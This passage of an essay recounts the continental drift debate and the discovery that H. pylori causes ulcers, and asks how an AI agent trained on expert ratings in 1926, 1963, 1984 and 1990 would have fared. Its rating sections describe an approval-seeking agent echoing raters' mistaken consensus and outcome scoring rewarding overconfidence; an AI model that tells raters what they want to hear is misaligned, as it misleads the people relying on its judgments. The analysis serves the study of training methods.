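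Wegener also thought that Greenland had parted from Europe during the recent ice ages, so he expected it to be moving fast enough to measure. Longitudes from expeditions in 1823, 1870 and 1906 seemed to show it drifting west by about 30 metres a year, according to the newspaper article *Wegener Theory*. Danish surveyors then measured the longitude of one pillar in west Greenland in 1927 and 1936, and got practically the same answer both times. J.W.W. (1939), in *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland*, reports that the survey's director blamed the apparent drift on primitive instruments and Wegener's excessive trust in them.

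Later evidence indicates that Greenland drifts about 2 centimetres a year, at least a thousand times slower than Wegener estimated. At that speed it moved about 18 centimetres between the two Danish measurements, too little for the surveyors to detect. Their result refuted Wegener's rate, but it was consistent with either slow drift or none.

### The strength of the crust

The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys made the main physical objection. Mountains stand for millions of years without flowing outwards under their own weight, so the rock beneath them must be strong. The forces Wegener proposed were too weak to push a continent through such rock, however long they acted. In *The Zebra Pattern*, the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley reports Jeffreys's verdict as "physically impossible" and wonders whether it still intimidated senior scientists forty years later.

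Jeffreys was right about Wegener's forces, but others were looking for better ones. Reginald Daly of Harvard proposed that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly, an Irish geologist trained in physics, suggested that heat from radioactivity periodically melts the layer beneath the continents and frees them to move. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, argued around 1930 that the same heat drives slow convection currents in the mantle, the thick layer below the crust. In his model, hot material rises where continents split, carries them along like a conveyor belt, and sinks at the ocean deeps.

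Holmes also had an answer to the objection that the mantle was too strong to flow. Earthquake waves pass through the mantle as though it were rigid, but they shake it for only seconds. The same rock could flow under a steady push lasting millions of years. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, which requires material below to flow in, and this gave Holmes some support. But the uplift showed only vertical motion, and nobody had yet measured the currents he proposed.

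### Why Americans resisted

In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes two views common among historians, that the symposium turned American geologists against Wegener and that its hostile papers were strong enough to justify rejecting every version of moving continents. It also notes that Americans had already discussed drift extensively before the meeting.

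According to Oreskes, American geologists were hostile to drift because of commitments they held before they had heard of Wegener. They prized the method of "multiple working hypotheses", which meant considering several explanations and weighing the evidence for each. Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and then looked for support. They also preferred John Pratt's version of isostasy, in which mountains float high because their rock is less dense, to George Airy's, in which the crust beneath them is thicker. The American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie had used Pratt's model to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States with great precision. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which contradicted Pratt's model, so Americans rejected drift rather than give up the model.

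The remaining commitment was to uniformitarianism, the principle that the past can be explained by what is observed in the present. Geologists inferred ancient climates by comparing fossil animals with living ones. If continents and oceans could change position, those comparisons would become unreliable.

Experience mattered too. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* points out that few North American geologists worked on the southern hemisphere, where much of the best evidence lay. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the fossils without moving any continents, by proposing that narrow strips of land like Panama had risen between the continents and later subsided. Oreskes notes that the only evidence for these strips was the fossil distribution they were supposed to explain, yet the idea was popular enough to end the American debate for two decades. In 1944 Willis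 called drift "a fairytale".

Europeans were more receptive, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. A reviewer in *Nature* in 1922 thought the theory might rival the Copernican revolution if confirmed, and Émile Argand in Switzerland and Alexander du Toit in South Africa both built on it. But Jeffreys, who opposed drift, was British. Over three decades, the German journal *Petermanns Geographische Mitteilungen* printed seven major articles in favour of drift and four against, but Köppen and Wegener's brother Kurt wrote six of the seven between them.

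Oreskes argues that drift did not fail for lack of a mechanism, since Holmes had proposed essentially the right one. But not everyone who followed the debate knew of his proposal. Morley, who was working on rock magnetism and knew the drift debate, learned only later that Holmes had anticipated the idea that excited him in the early 1960s. Vine's *Spreading of the Ocean Floor* (1966) also names the lack of a plausible mechanism as one of the main obstacles throughout the controversy. The geophysicist Milsom also criticizes Oreskes for neglecting the quality of the data available to geologists. The American commitments probably explain why the reaction was so fierce, but they are less convincing as the whole reason for withholding belief.

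### Magnetism in old rocks

The evidence that reopened the question came from physicists who were studying the Earth's magnetic field. When lava cools below a temperature called the Curie point, its iron minerals lock in the direction of the field at that place and time. The field is horizontal near the equator and vertical near the poles. If it resembles the field of a bar magnet lying along the Earth's axis, a rock that formed at latitude λ has a magnetic dip I given by

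tan I = 2 tan λ.

A dip of 49° therefore means the rock formed about 30° from the equator, wherever it is now. The rock's horizontal magnetic direction shows which way the pole lay, and the two measurements together give the pole's position.

In the 1950s, British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found that the pole's apparent position had changed over geological time. Either the pole or the continents had moved. If only the pole had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent would point to the same place. But in 1957 Philip Dubois compared the pole's apparent paths for Europe and North America and found them separated by about the distance expected if the Atlantic had opened between the two continents. By the end of the decade, results from India and Australia also favoured continental drift.

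Sceptics still had reasonable grounds for doubt. Morley found that banging some of his samples on a table could turn their magnetism by as much as 90°. Repeated exposure to a weakening alternating field removed the unstable part, but the paths for older rocks remained confusing. Some rocks were also magnetised exactly backwards. Runcorn thought the Earth's field had reversed, while several American specialists thought certain minerals reversed themselves as they cooled, and the argument lasted about fifteen years.

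### Stripes on the sea floor

In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess revived the idea of convection in a report to the US Office of Naval Research, and Robert Dietz published a similar theory in 1961. Hot material rises at the mid-ocean ridges and forms new sea floor, which moves outwards on both sides and sinks at the ocean trenches. Dietz called this sea-floor spreading. Sea-floor spreading avoids Jeffreys's objection to continents pushing through solid rock, because the sea floor moves with the continents.

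Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff towed a magnetometer back and forth across the north-eastern Pacific. Their map, published in 1961, showed parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism, some of them 1,000 kilometres long. Neither underwater hills nor buried sheets of dense rock explained the pattern.

In *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges* (1963), Vine and Matthews combined sea-floor spreading with reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. New crust at a ridge is magnetized in the field's current direction and then moves away on both sides. Crust that forms after the field reverses is magnetized in the opposite direction. The sea floor therefore records the reversals as alternating normal and reversed stripes on each side of the ridge.

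Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews used a new survey of part of a ridge in the Indian Ocean to calculate how two volcano-like features there were magnetised. One appeared to be magnetised roughly in today's direction and the other in reverse. A model with all the crust magnetised in today's direction matched the measurements poorly, but a model with blocks about 20 kilometres wide, magnetised in alternating directions, reproduced their main features. Vine and Matthews acknowledged that strips of strongly and weakly magnetised rock could also produce a striped magnetic pattern, but thought this less plausible.

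Vine later conceded that there had been "very little concrete evidence" when they proposed the idea. Many researchers thought the Pacific stripes were not parallel to any ridge, and one leading specialist denied that ridge crests had parallel stripes. In a 1963 US Navy survey, aircraft flew 58 parallel lines across the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland. The results contradicted the specialist's claim, showing stripes parallel to the ridge and symmetrical on either side.

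The widths of the stripes provided a stricter test. Other researchers had dated the reversals over the past 4 million years from lava on land, so a single spreading rate for each ridge should predict where all its stripes lie. Vine found that 1 centimetre a year on each side fitted the Reykjanes Ridge and 4.4 centimetres fitted a ridge in the Pacific. At a third ridge, off Vancouver Island, the rate at first seemed erratic. Then researchers studying lava discovered a short period of normal polarity that the older timeline had missed. With that period included, the spreading rate was almost constant. Vine remarked that he and his colleague Tuzo Wilson could have predicted the period if they had trusted the theory more.

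In 1967 and 1968, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and independently Jason Morgan, described these movements as rotations of rigid plates on a sphere. By the early 1970s, most earth scientists accepted the resulting theory, plate tectonics.

### The paper that belonged with martinis

Morley had reached the same explanation of the stripes before Vine and Matthews published theirs. He sent a short paper to *Nature* in February 1963, and the journal replied two months later that it had no room. He then tried the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which rejected the paper in late August. According to *The Zebra Pattern*, the referee thought the idea "most appropriate over martinis". In Morley (1986), *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting*, the referee recommends a cocktail party rather than martinis, so the exact wording is uncertain. *Nature* published Vine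 and Matthews's article on 7 September.

Morley's paper included a rough speed. One pair of stripes was about 35 kilometres wide, and the field seemed to reverse about every half a million years. A pair therefore took a million years to form, which gives 3.5 centimetres a year. ISED's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*, a Canadian government account, says both journals found the idea too speculative, although *Nature* gave Morley a different reason. Vine and Matthews made nearly the same testable prediction, but they had a new survey and computer models to show, whereas Morley had reinterpreted other people's data. That difference may explain part of their better luck.

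The referee judged the paper by its assumptions and gave too little weight to how well it explained the map of magnetic stripes, which had baffled the people who made it. Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. The theory needed three assumptions: that the Earth's field reverses, that permanent magnetism dominates in the ocean crust, and that the sea floor spreads. A referee who gave each an independent 50% chance would give the theory a 1 in 8 chance. But the stripes were themselves evidence. Suppose they were certain to appear if all three assumptions held, and had only a 5% chance of appearing otherwise. The probability of the theory then rises to 0.125/(0.125 + 0.875 × 0.05), or about 74%.

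### Pursuing a theory without believing it

The philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argue that geologists in the 1920s had good reasons not to accept Wegener's theory, but that it was worth pursuing. Accepting a theory means treating it as established knowledge, while pursuing it means spending time and money developing and testing it. They think Holmes's model strengthened the case for pursuit, but that the evidence for it was still too thin for acceptance.

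People at the time treated these as separate questions. Daly helped secure money from the Carnegie Institution of Washington for du Toit to visit South America in 1923 and test Wegener's claim that its rocks matched those of southern Africa, which they did. Wegener described drift as a working hypothesis pending confirmation by measurements. If American geologists had consistently followed their rule of multiple working hypotheses, they would also have kept investigating drift alongside its rivals.

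Whether it is rational to pursue a theory also depends on who pursues it. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer define pursuit as rational for a particular person or group if it serves a particular set of goals. Du Toit had matching rocks near him, so he had more reason to work on drift than an oil geologist in Texas.

Whether a theory is true and whether it is worth pursuing are not entirely separate questions, however. A study is worth its cost only if the chance that the theory is true, multiplied by the value of finding out, exceeds that cost. At a 10% chance, the discovery has to be worth ten times the cost of the study, a modest requirement for a theory of the whole Earth. At one in a million, hardly any study qualifies. Anyone who took Jeffreys's "physically impossible" literally therefore had no reason to pursue drift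 either. *Rationally warranted promise* proposes that competent evaluators judge an idea's promise by virtues such as explanatory power and coherence. These are also reasons to believe a theory, so experts who misjudge them may get both questions wrong.

It is also uncertain how much pursuing drift in 1926 would have achieved. The decisive evidence came from research on the Earth's magnetic field and from sea-floor surveys that the US Navy supported for military purposes. Du Toit's comparison of rocks was feasible and useful, but most of the instruments that produced the decisive evidence did not yet exist. The distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it still holds for drift, because the theory had a reasonable chance of being right and there were affordable ways to test it, though pursuing it did not guarantee a quick answer.

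### Rating an agent in 1926

For this test, the raters are prominent American geologists and geodesists, such as Schuchert, Willis and Bowie. The agent may use Wegener's evidence and the known objections to it, but not Holmes's model, which came later. A sensible probability that the continents had moved might have been between 20% and 50%, with a much lower probability that Wegener was right about the forces and dates. The best advice was probably to hold that moderate confidence and investigate. These figures and the verdicts below are inferences.

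An agent seeking immediate approval would have called continental drift unscientific. An agent rewarded only for truth would also have denied drift if it were 40% sure the claim was true and could only assert or deny it. The agent therefore has to be able to state a probability.

Considered rating would have helped less here than with hand disinfection, because the American objections were partly about how science should be done, and reading more of Wegener would have confirmed that he wrote like an advocate. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, doubts that evidence alone ended the debate and emphasises a change in scientists' style of thought. Weber and Šešelja reply that scientific reasons explain all the main developments. The magnetic stripes support their reply, since that evidence changed minds within a few years. But if Pellegrini is even partly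 right, two panels with different styles of thought could have studied the same file in 1926 and rated it differently.

Raters judging an agent's proposed next steps would have rewarded a research programme, though perhaps the wrong one. Measuring Greenland's longitude again was cheap and objective, and Wegener wanted it done. Surveyors found no movement. A good agent would have said beforehand that such a result could rule out drift of metres a year but not of centimetres. Raters who thought Wegener's estimate of the speed was part of the claim might not have rewarded that caveat. Du Toit's expedition was the better proposal, and an American institution paid for it.

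Rating forecasts about drift only after the result was known would have meant waiting about forty years, and this single case would have favoured an overconfident agent. Suppose raters penalise a forecast by the square of its error. Once drift turned out to be true, the penalty would be 0.0025 for an enthusiast who had said 95%, 0.36 for a moderate who had said 40%, and 0.96 for a sceptic who had said 2%. The enthusiast would do best even if their reasoning was poor. Moderate confidence is rewarded only over a long record of such claims. If each claim has a 40% chance of being true, the average penalties are 0.24 for the moderate, 0.38 for the sceptic and 0.54 for the enthusiast.

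### Rating an agent in 1963

By September 1963 the agent would have had two claims to rate, that continents move and that the magnetic stripes record seafloor spreading. The comparison between continents made it at least as likely as not that they move. The claim about the stripes was riskier but easier to test.

Immediate ratings of the explanation for the stripes would still have been low. The referee's note was one such rating, and when Morley presented the idea to about 40 geologists and geophysicists in Quebec that June, nobody asked a question. Considered ratings should have been better, because the raters could have examined the Pacific map, the evidence for reversals and the lack of a good alternative. Still, caution about the explanation would have been reasonable until someone had mapped a ridge in detail.

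The obvious next step was to map the magnetism on both sides of a ridge and check whether the two halves matched. This needed no new technology, and the Navy was already flying such a survey in 1963. Even a referee who thought the theory was fit only for talk over drinks could have approved the survey. The results were clear by 1966, so an agent in 1963 that was rewarded after the results came in would have waited only three years.

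### Raters from several countries and disciplines

A developer in 1926 could have avoided the appearance of unanimity by recruiting raters in Johannesburg, Zurich and London as well as New York. The American view would not have met the philosopher Peter Vickers's criterion for secure consensus, which requires near-unanimous agreement across a large and diverse international community. An agent trained on text from the time, like talkie with its 1930 cutoff, could also have read both supporters and critics of drift.

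Mixing American and other raters would not by itself have produced moderate confidence. Suppose 10% of American raters and 50% of the others prefer an answer that favours drift to one that rejects it. If the developer hires equal numbers from each group, 30% of all raters prefer the favourable answer. Under the formula from Slocum and colleagues, with β = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the trained agent would give about one favourable answer in 4,800. The developer would have to ask raters for probabilities, or keep the national groups separate and have the agent report that they disagree.

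Consulting more disciplines is not a simple solution either. The meteorologist Charles Brooks and the glacial geologist Arthur Coleman both knew a great deal about ancient climates, and neither found anything of value in drift. In 1963, experts in each discipline knew only part of the argument. Morley recalled that most geophysicists did not read geology and few geologists understood rock magnetism. At a conference in San Francisco that August, he explained his idea to Runcorn and Hess together. Runcorn, a leading authority on rock magnetism, did not appear to be listening. Hess, who had proposed that the sea floor spreads, wanted to meet again.

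## The bacterial cause of peptic ulcers, 1954 to 1994

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. For most of the twentieth century doctors blamed stomach acid, and many thought stress made ulcers worse. In the early 1980s Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, and Barry Marshall, a trainee gastroenterologist there, found a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, in nearly all their ulcer patients. Most specialists doubted that it mattered. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised doctors to treat infected ulcer patients with antibiotics, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize.

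Unlike the opponents of Semmelweis and Wegener, the doctors who doubted that a bacterium caused ulcers had support from controlled trials. In those trials, drugs that reduced stomach acid healed ulcers. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, which doctors could take as a sign that patients needed to stay on them.

### The case for acid

The medical saying "No acid, no ulcer" dates from 1910. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces how it became the basis of treatment. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity alone could produce ulcers, and in 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. Vagotomy remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

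Cimetidine, a drug that suppresses acid, came next. *Cimetidine treatment of duodenal ulceration* (1978) reported a double-blind trial of 85 patients in which 84% of those on the drug healed within six weeks, against 38% on placebo. Continued treatment also kept most ulcers from returning. Bardhan, Saul and colleagues (1979) found in *Double-blind comparison of cimetidine and placebo in the maintenance of healing* that only 4 of 29 patients relapsed during six months on the drug.

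These results were sound, and acid does contribute to the disease. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) describes corrosive juice squirting out of the stomach onto a lining that infection has already damaged. Reducing the acid gives the lining a chance to heal, but the infection remains when treatment ends.

Bacterial theories had a worse record. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Rosenow argued that streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils reached the stomach through the blood, and he recommended removing the infected parts. Other researchers could not reproduce his results, and patients with infected teeth were often otherwise healthy. Meanwhile, psychological explanations became more popular. Physicians looked for an "ulcer personality", and the surge of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War seemed to confirm that stress caused them.

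### Palmer's biopsies

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. He attributed earlier sightings to contamination.

Palmer used the standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin, which colours tissue blue and pink. It also colours bacteria, so a thin layer of them hardly stands out from the cells beneath. A silver stain turns spiral bacteria dark against a paler background. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had pointed out in 1940 that silver was the better stain for these organisms, and Palmer cited their paper.

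His large sample could not make up for the stain. If a third of his subjects, about 390 people, carried the bacterium and his method detected even 1% of carriers, he would have had only about a 2% chance of finding none. Finding none in 1,180 people was therefore a hint that the method was faulty, at least to a reader who trusted the earlier sightings.

Other pathologists also worked with poorly preserved specimens. Warren explains that surgeons who removed a stomach clamped it at both ends, so preservative soaked in slowly from the outside. The lining decayed before the preservative reached it, and the bacteria disappeared. They survived only along the cut edge, where the preservative arrived quickly, and there they looked like contamination. In the 1970s, flexible endoscopes allowed doctors to take small samples from living patients and put them straight into preservative.

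### Warren's slides and Marshall's cultures

In June 1979 Warren noticed a thin blue line on the surface of an inflamed stomach sample. Under high magnification he thought it consisted of bacteria, but his colleagues could not see them. He applied a silver stain that he happened to be experimenting with for other infections, and it made the bacteria obvious. His colleagues then doubted that the bacteria were important and challenged him to find more cases. He eventually found them in about a third of stomach biopsies.

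The clinicians were harder to convince. "Everybody knows the stomach is sterile," they told him, and if bacteria were there, somebody would have described them already. People had been describing them for a century, mostly in animals, but few doctors knew of the reports. Those who accepted that the bacteria were there thought the organisms had settled in tissue that was already inflamed.

Marshall joined Warren in 1981. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) recounts that he first looked up the records of 25 patients with the bacteria and found no consistent pattern. Only two had duodenal ulcers. A senior colleague told him to "stop buggerising around and do a proper study". The study that followed covered 100 consecutive patients, and the investigators examined the samples without knowing which patients had which disease.

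Growing the bacteria took luck. The laboratory treated the samples like throat swabs and threw out any dish that showed no growth after 48 hours, including those from the first 34 attempts. Over Easter 1982, the staff were busy with an outbreak of resistant *Staphylococcus* and left the dishes longer than usual. By the Tuesday after the holiday, small transparent colonies had appeared.

Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, found the bacteria in 58 of the 100 patients and grew them from 11. Every patient with a duodenal ulcer had the bacteria, as did about 80% of those with a stomach ulcer. But many infected patients had no ulcer, and the infection had no clear connection with any symptom except burping and bad breath. Marshall and Warren concluded only that the bacteria "may be an important factor" in causing the disease.

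### Trouble getting published

The Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected an abstract of the results for its annual conference. Marshall instead presented the results at a workshop in Brussels on *Campylobacter*, a related group of bacteria. According to *Delayed Gratification*, an article in a student research journal, microbiologists there started projects to look for the organism, while many gastroenterologists called the theory "preposterous".

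*The Lancet* published two preliminary letters in June 1983, five months after Warren and Marshall had sent them, because an editor had held them up to ask why there were two. The full paper reached the journal in January 1984. The editors wanted to publish it, but Warren says they could find no reviewers who believed it. Van Der Weyden and colleagues say the editors could find none who would agree that it was important. Martin Skirrow, the microbiologist who had chaired the Brussels meeting, had the work repeated in his own laboratory, got similar results and told *The Lancet*. The paper appeared unaltered in June. An accompanying editorial said the work would be "very important indeed" if the hypothesis of cause and effect proved valid.

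### From association to cause

Researchers traditionally try to show that a microbe causes a disease by satisfying Koch's postulates, which include producing the disease by infecting a healthy host. Marshall had failed to infect animals, so in mid-1984 he drank about a billion of the bacteria. After five days he had bad breath, nausea and vomiting. A biopsy on the tenth day showed severe inflammation of the stomach and many bacteria. The symptoms went away without treatment after two weeks, but he took antibiotics because his wife insisted.

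Marshall gave himself gastritis, not an ulcer, despite the title of Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. The experiment was good evidence that the bacteria could inflame a healthy stomach, which answered the suggestion that they only colonized stomachs that were already inflamed, but it left open whether they caused ulcers. The Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling* dates the drink to July, a month after *The Lancet* had published his paper, which casts doubt on the popular story that he drank the broth because nobody would listen.

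In 1986, Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues began the trial that tested the bacterium's role in ulcers, reported in *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori* (1988). They enrolled 100 consecutive patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of either cimetidine or bismuth, a traditional ulcer remedy that Marshall had found killed the bacterium in the laboratory. For the first ten days, patients also took either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. The infection cleared in 70% of patients on bismuth and tinidazole, 27% on bismuth and placebo, 5% on cimetidine and tinidazole, and none on cimetidine and placebo.

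When the infection cleared, 92% of ulcers healed, compared with 61% when it persisted. Of the healed ulcers, 21% came back within a year if the infection had cleared and 84% if it had persisted.

The 92% and 61% are the healing rates for patients who cleared the infection and patients who kept it, not for patients on antibiotics and on standard treatment, as the Bangor Daily News (2024) reports. The difference matters because the researchers assigned the drugs at random but could not control whose infection cleared, and patients who cleared it might have differed in other ways. A rough calculation comes closer to comparing the randomly assigned groups. If the healing and relapse rates depended only on whether the infection cleared, about 54% of patients given eight weeks of bismuth and ten days of tinidazole would have been healed and still free of ulcers after a year, against about 10% of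 those given cimetidine and placebo.

Warren also graded the inflammation in the trial's biopsies on a scale from 0 to 36. The score was usually above 20 while the bacteria were present and mostly below 20 two weeks after successful treatment.

Six years later the NIH held a conference to settle the question. According to The Biomedical Scientist's *Acute gastritis and Nobel Prize*, most of the 22 researchers who attended agreed that the bacterium caused ulcers, and on 9 February 1994 the panel recommended antimicrobial drugs for infected ulcer patients.

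### Whether the sceptics were too slow

In popular accounts such as Discover's, the medical elite were wrong and "didn't want to hear otherwise". The physician Kimball Atwood disagrees in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*. He argues that strong data supported the acid theory, with healing rates above 90% on treatment and about 30% on placebo. Earlier reports of stomach bacteria had been inconsistent, and nobody had grown the organism. Without a culture, doctors could not tell which antibiotics would kill it, and they would have been risking real side effects to treat something that might not exist. He also thinks the discovery could hardly have come much earlier, since it needed flexible endoscopes and methods for growing delicate bacteria.

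Atwood's case is persuasive for the years before 1984. It is less persuasive for the clinicians who told Warren the bacteria were not there, because he had silver-stained slides and electron micrographs to show them. After 1984 the doubters asked for evidence that the infection came first and that removing it prevented ulcers. They were right to ask for both, and most of the profession changed its mind within ten years of the main *Lancet* paper. It took four of those years to get a trial. The six years between the trial and the NIH statement are harder to defend in full, though a single trial of 100 patients from the laboratory that had proposed the theory did need repeating.

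Marshall's manner may have slowed acceptance of his theory. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall came across as "a zealot" and that Marshall had called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results, but he kept no usable record of outcomes. In 1967 he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in which eminent professors would treat 50 patients conventionally and 50 with his pills. He wrote that he could understand why the authorities refused to approve the remedy, but not why they refused to test it. They refused again, a medical disciplinary committee later fined him, and he died in 1980.

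Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but points out that he looked just like a quack, with his testimonials and pleas for a fair trial. Lykoudis could never say which microbe he was killing, which is a good reason to withhold approval of the pills. It seems a weaker reason to refuse a 100-patient trial, since the disease was common and the result would have been visible within a year or two.

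### Zollman's model

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to introduce a mathematical model of how a scientific community can give up a good idea too soon. In his account, scientists took both bacterial and acid theories seriously until Palmer's study, which was careful and widely read but reached the wrong conclusion. Each scientist who then dropped the bacterial theory behaved reasonably, but together their choices set research back thirty years.

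In the model, scientists choose between two treatments whose success rates they do not know. A scientist's belief about each treatment is a beta distribution, which works like a record of past patients with S successes and F failures, giving an estimated success rate of S/(S + F). The starting records are small and random, so scientists begin with different opinions. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment that looks better to them and never tries the other just to learn about it. They then update their records with their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

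Suppose an acid drug works in 50% of patients and an antibiotic in 60%. Three doctors, Anna, Ben and Eva, all start with a record of 5 successes in 10 for the acid drug. Anna and Ben start with 3 in 5 for the antibiotic, so they use it, and Eva starts with 2 in 5, so she uses the acid drug. Each treats ten patients. Anna is unlucky and cures 3, Ben cures 6, and Eva cures 5. Their records for the antibiotic are now as follows:

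| Doctor | At the start | Knowing only their own results | Knowing everyone's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Ben | 3 of 5 (60%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Eva | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |

The estimate for the acid drug is still 50%. If the doctors share all their results, all three now prefer the acid drug and stop giving the antibiotic, so they can't discover that Anna was unlucky. They will return to the antibiotic only if a run of bad results lowers their estimate for the acid drug below 48%.

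If they see only their own results, Anna gives up the antibiotic but Ben carries on. Suppose he treats another 100 patients with it, cures 60, and then shows the others all his results. Anna's estimate for the antibiotic becomes 72 of 125, or 58%, and Eva's becomes 68 of 115, or 59%. Both switch to the antibiotic, so everyone now uses the better treatment.

Zollman simulated this many times with two nearly equal treatments, which worked in 50% and 49.9% of cases. Groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. Stubbornness also helped. When scientists started with very strong opinions, full sharing became the best arrangement, because no early result could rush them all into choosing the same treatment. Stubborn scientists who also shared little often failed to agree within 10,000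 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test both options and then ends.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that sharing less is an advantage only for a narrow range of settings, chiefly when the two treatments are hard to tell apart. In the 1988 trial, clearing the infection cut relapses from 84% to 21%. With a difference that large, sharing the result widely could only help once someone had run the trial.

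### Whether the ulcer case fits the model

Radomski and colleagues object that doctors had abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published anything. They searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and analysed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the letters "acid". Bacterial explanations of chronic gastritis, a lasting inflammation of the stomach lining, had little support either. According to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*, Schindler, an expert on gastritis, wrote in 1947 that nobody had convincingly proved a bacterial cause for it "in a single case".

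They also dispute that doctors were choosing between only two theories. By 1950 many doctors thought ulcers had several causes, including acid, heredity, personality and emotional strain. They doubt that wide circulation alone explains Palmer's influence, because the more people read a flawed study, the more likely someone is to notice the flaw. Freedberg and Barron's advice about silver stains was in print, so any reader of Palmer's study could have cited it.

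The search covers only English-language papers, starts in 1943, and relies on subject labels that software assigned to many of the papers. It therefore shows that the theory was nearly abandoned by then, but not why. Palmer may still have discouraged its revival by giving doubters a large study to cite. But Zollman's story requires a community that was actively testing both ideas until one misleading result spread through it, and there is little sign of such a community in 1953. His model still shows that this could happen, but the ulcer case is poor evidence that it did.

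Losing interest in the bacterial theory was a separate mistake. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, in the same sense that continental drift was worth pursuing in the 1920s.

### Rating an agent in 1984

The obvious raters are gastroenterologists, and the obvious date is June 1984, when the *Lancet* paper appeared. The agent may use the 100-patient study, Skirrow's replication and the cimetidine trials, but not the later trial. It has to judge separately whether the bacteria live in the stomach and whether they cause ulcers. The first was close to certain by then, and a probability of around one half would have been sensible for the second. These estimates and the verdicts that follow are inferences.

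From immediate ratings, the agent would have learned that the stomach is sterile and that cimetidine is the treatment for ulcers. Recommending cimetidine was decent advice for a patient in pain that week. To judge by Brussels, microbiologists would have rated the bacterial theory much higher. A developer might well have thought to ask them about a bacterium, but a company building an ulcer adviser would more naturally have hired ulcer specialists.

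A considered rating could have corrected the first answer quickly if the raters had examined Palmer's study as closely as Warren's slides. Anyone who compared the two stains on one infected sample would have seen why Palmer found nothing. On whether the bacteria caused ulcers, careful raters would have mostly agreed with the *Lancet* editorial, and they would have rightly given a high score to an agent that said "possibly".

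Next-step ratings look most favourable here. Gastroenterologists already ran relapse trials of cimetidine, so a trial that added an antibiotic would have been ordinary work for them. It would not have needed to be large. At the rates found in 1988, about 35% of ulcers healed with bismuth and tinidazole should have come back within a year, compared with 84% of those healed with cimetidine alone. With 25 healed patients in each group, there would be about 9 relapses compared with 21, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred trials.

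Lykoudis proposed much the same experiment in 1967, without success. The difference in 1984 was a photograph of the bacterium and a culture that other laboratories could grow. Experts will apparently approve a test of a claim they disbelieve once they can see the thing being studied. An agent in 1967 would therefore have done better to recommend silver-staining fresh biopsies before proposing the experiment.

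Ratings based on outcomes would have depended on when raters checked the results. At six weeks, cimetidine had healed 84% of ulcers, so an agent that recommended it would have earned a nearly perfect rating. A year later, most of those patients were off the drug and had ulcers again. Similarly, the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study changed their ratings once they found out what they had bought. A developer who collected ratings at the end of each course of treatment would have rewarded advice based on the acid theory indefinitely, even though the outcome data were accurate.

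### Rating an agent in 1990

By 1990 the agent could also use the 1988 trial and similar results on curing duodenal ulcers from Erik Rauws and Guido Tytgat in Amsterdam. A well-informed agent should have been at least 90% sure that the infection caused most duodenal ulcers, and should have told patients with repeated relapses that clearing it was probably their best chance of a cure.

Immediate ratings would probably still have penalised that answer, though less than in 1984, since the profession was divided and the NIH had not yet taken a position. Considered ratings should have favoured it. A rater who read the trial had to explain why relapses fell from 84% to 21% if the bacteria were harmless, and the acid theory offered no good explanation. The clearest difference from 1984, when an agent was right to hesitate, is that an agent still calling the theory unproven in 1990 would have been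 repeating its raters' habits.

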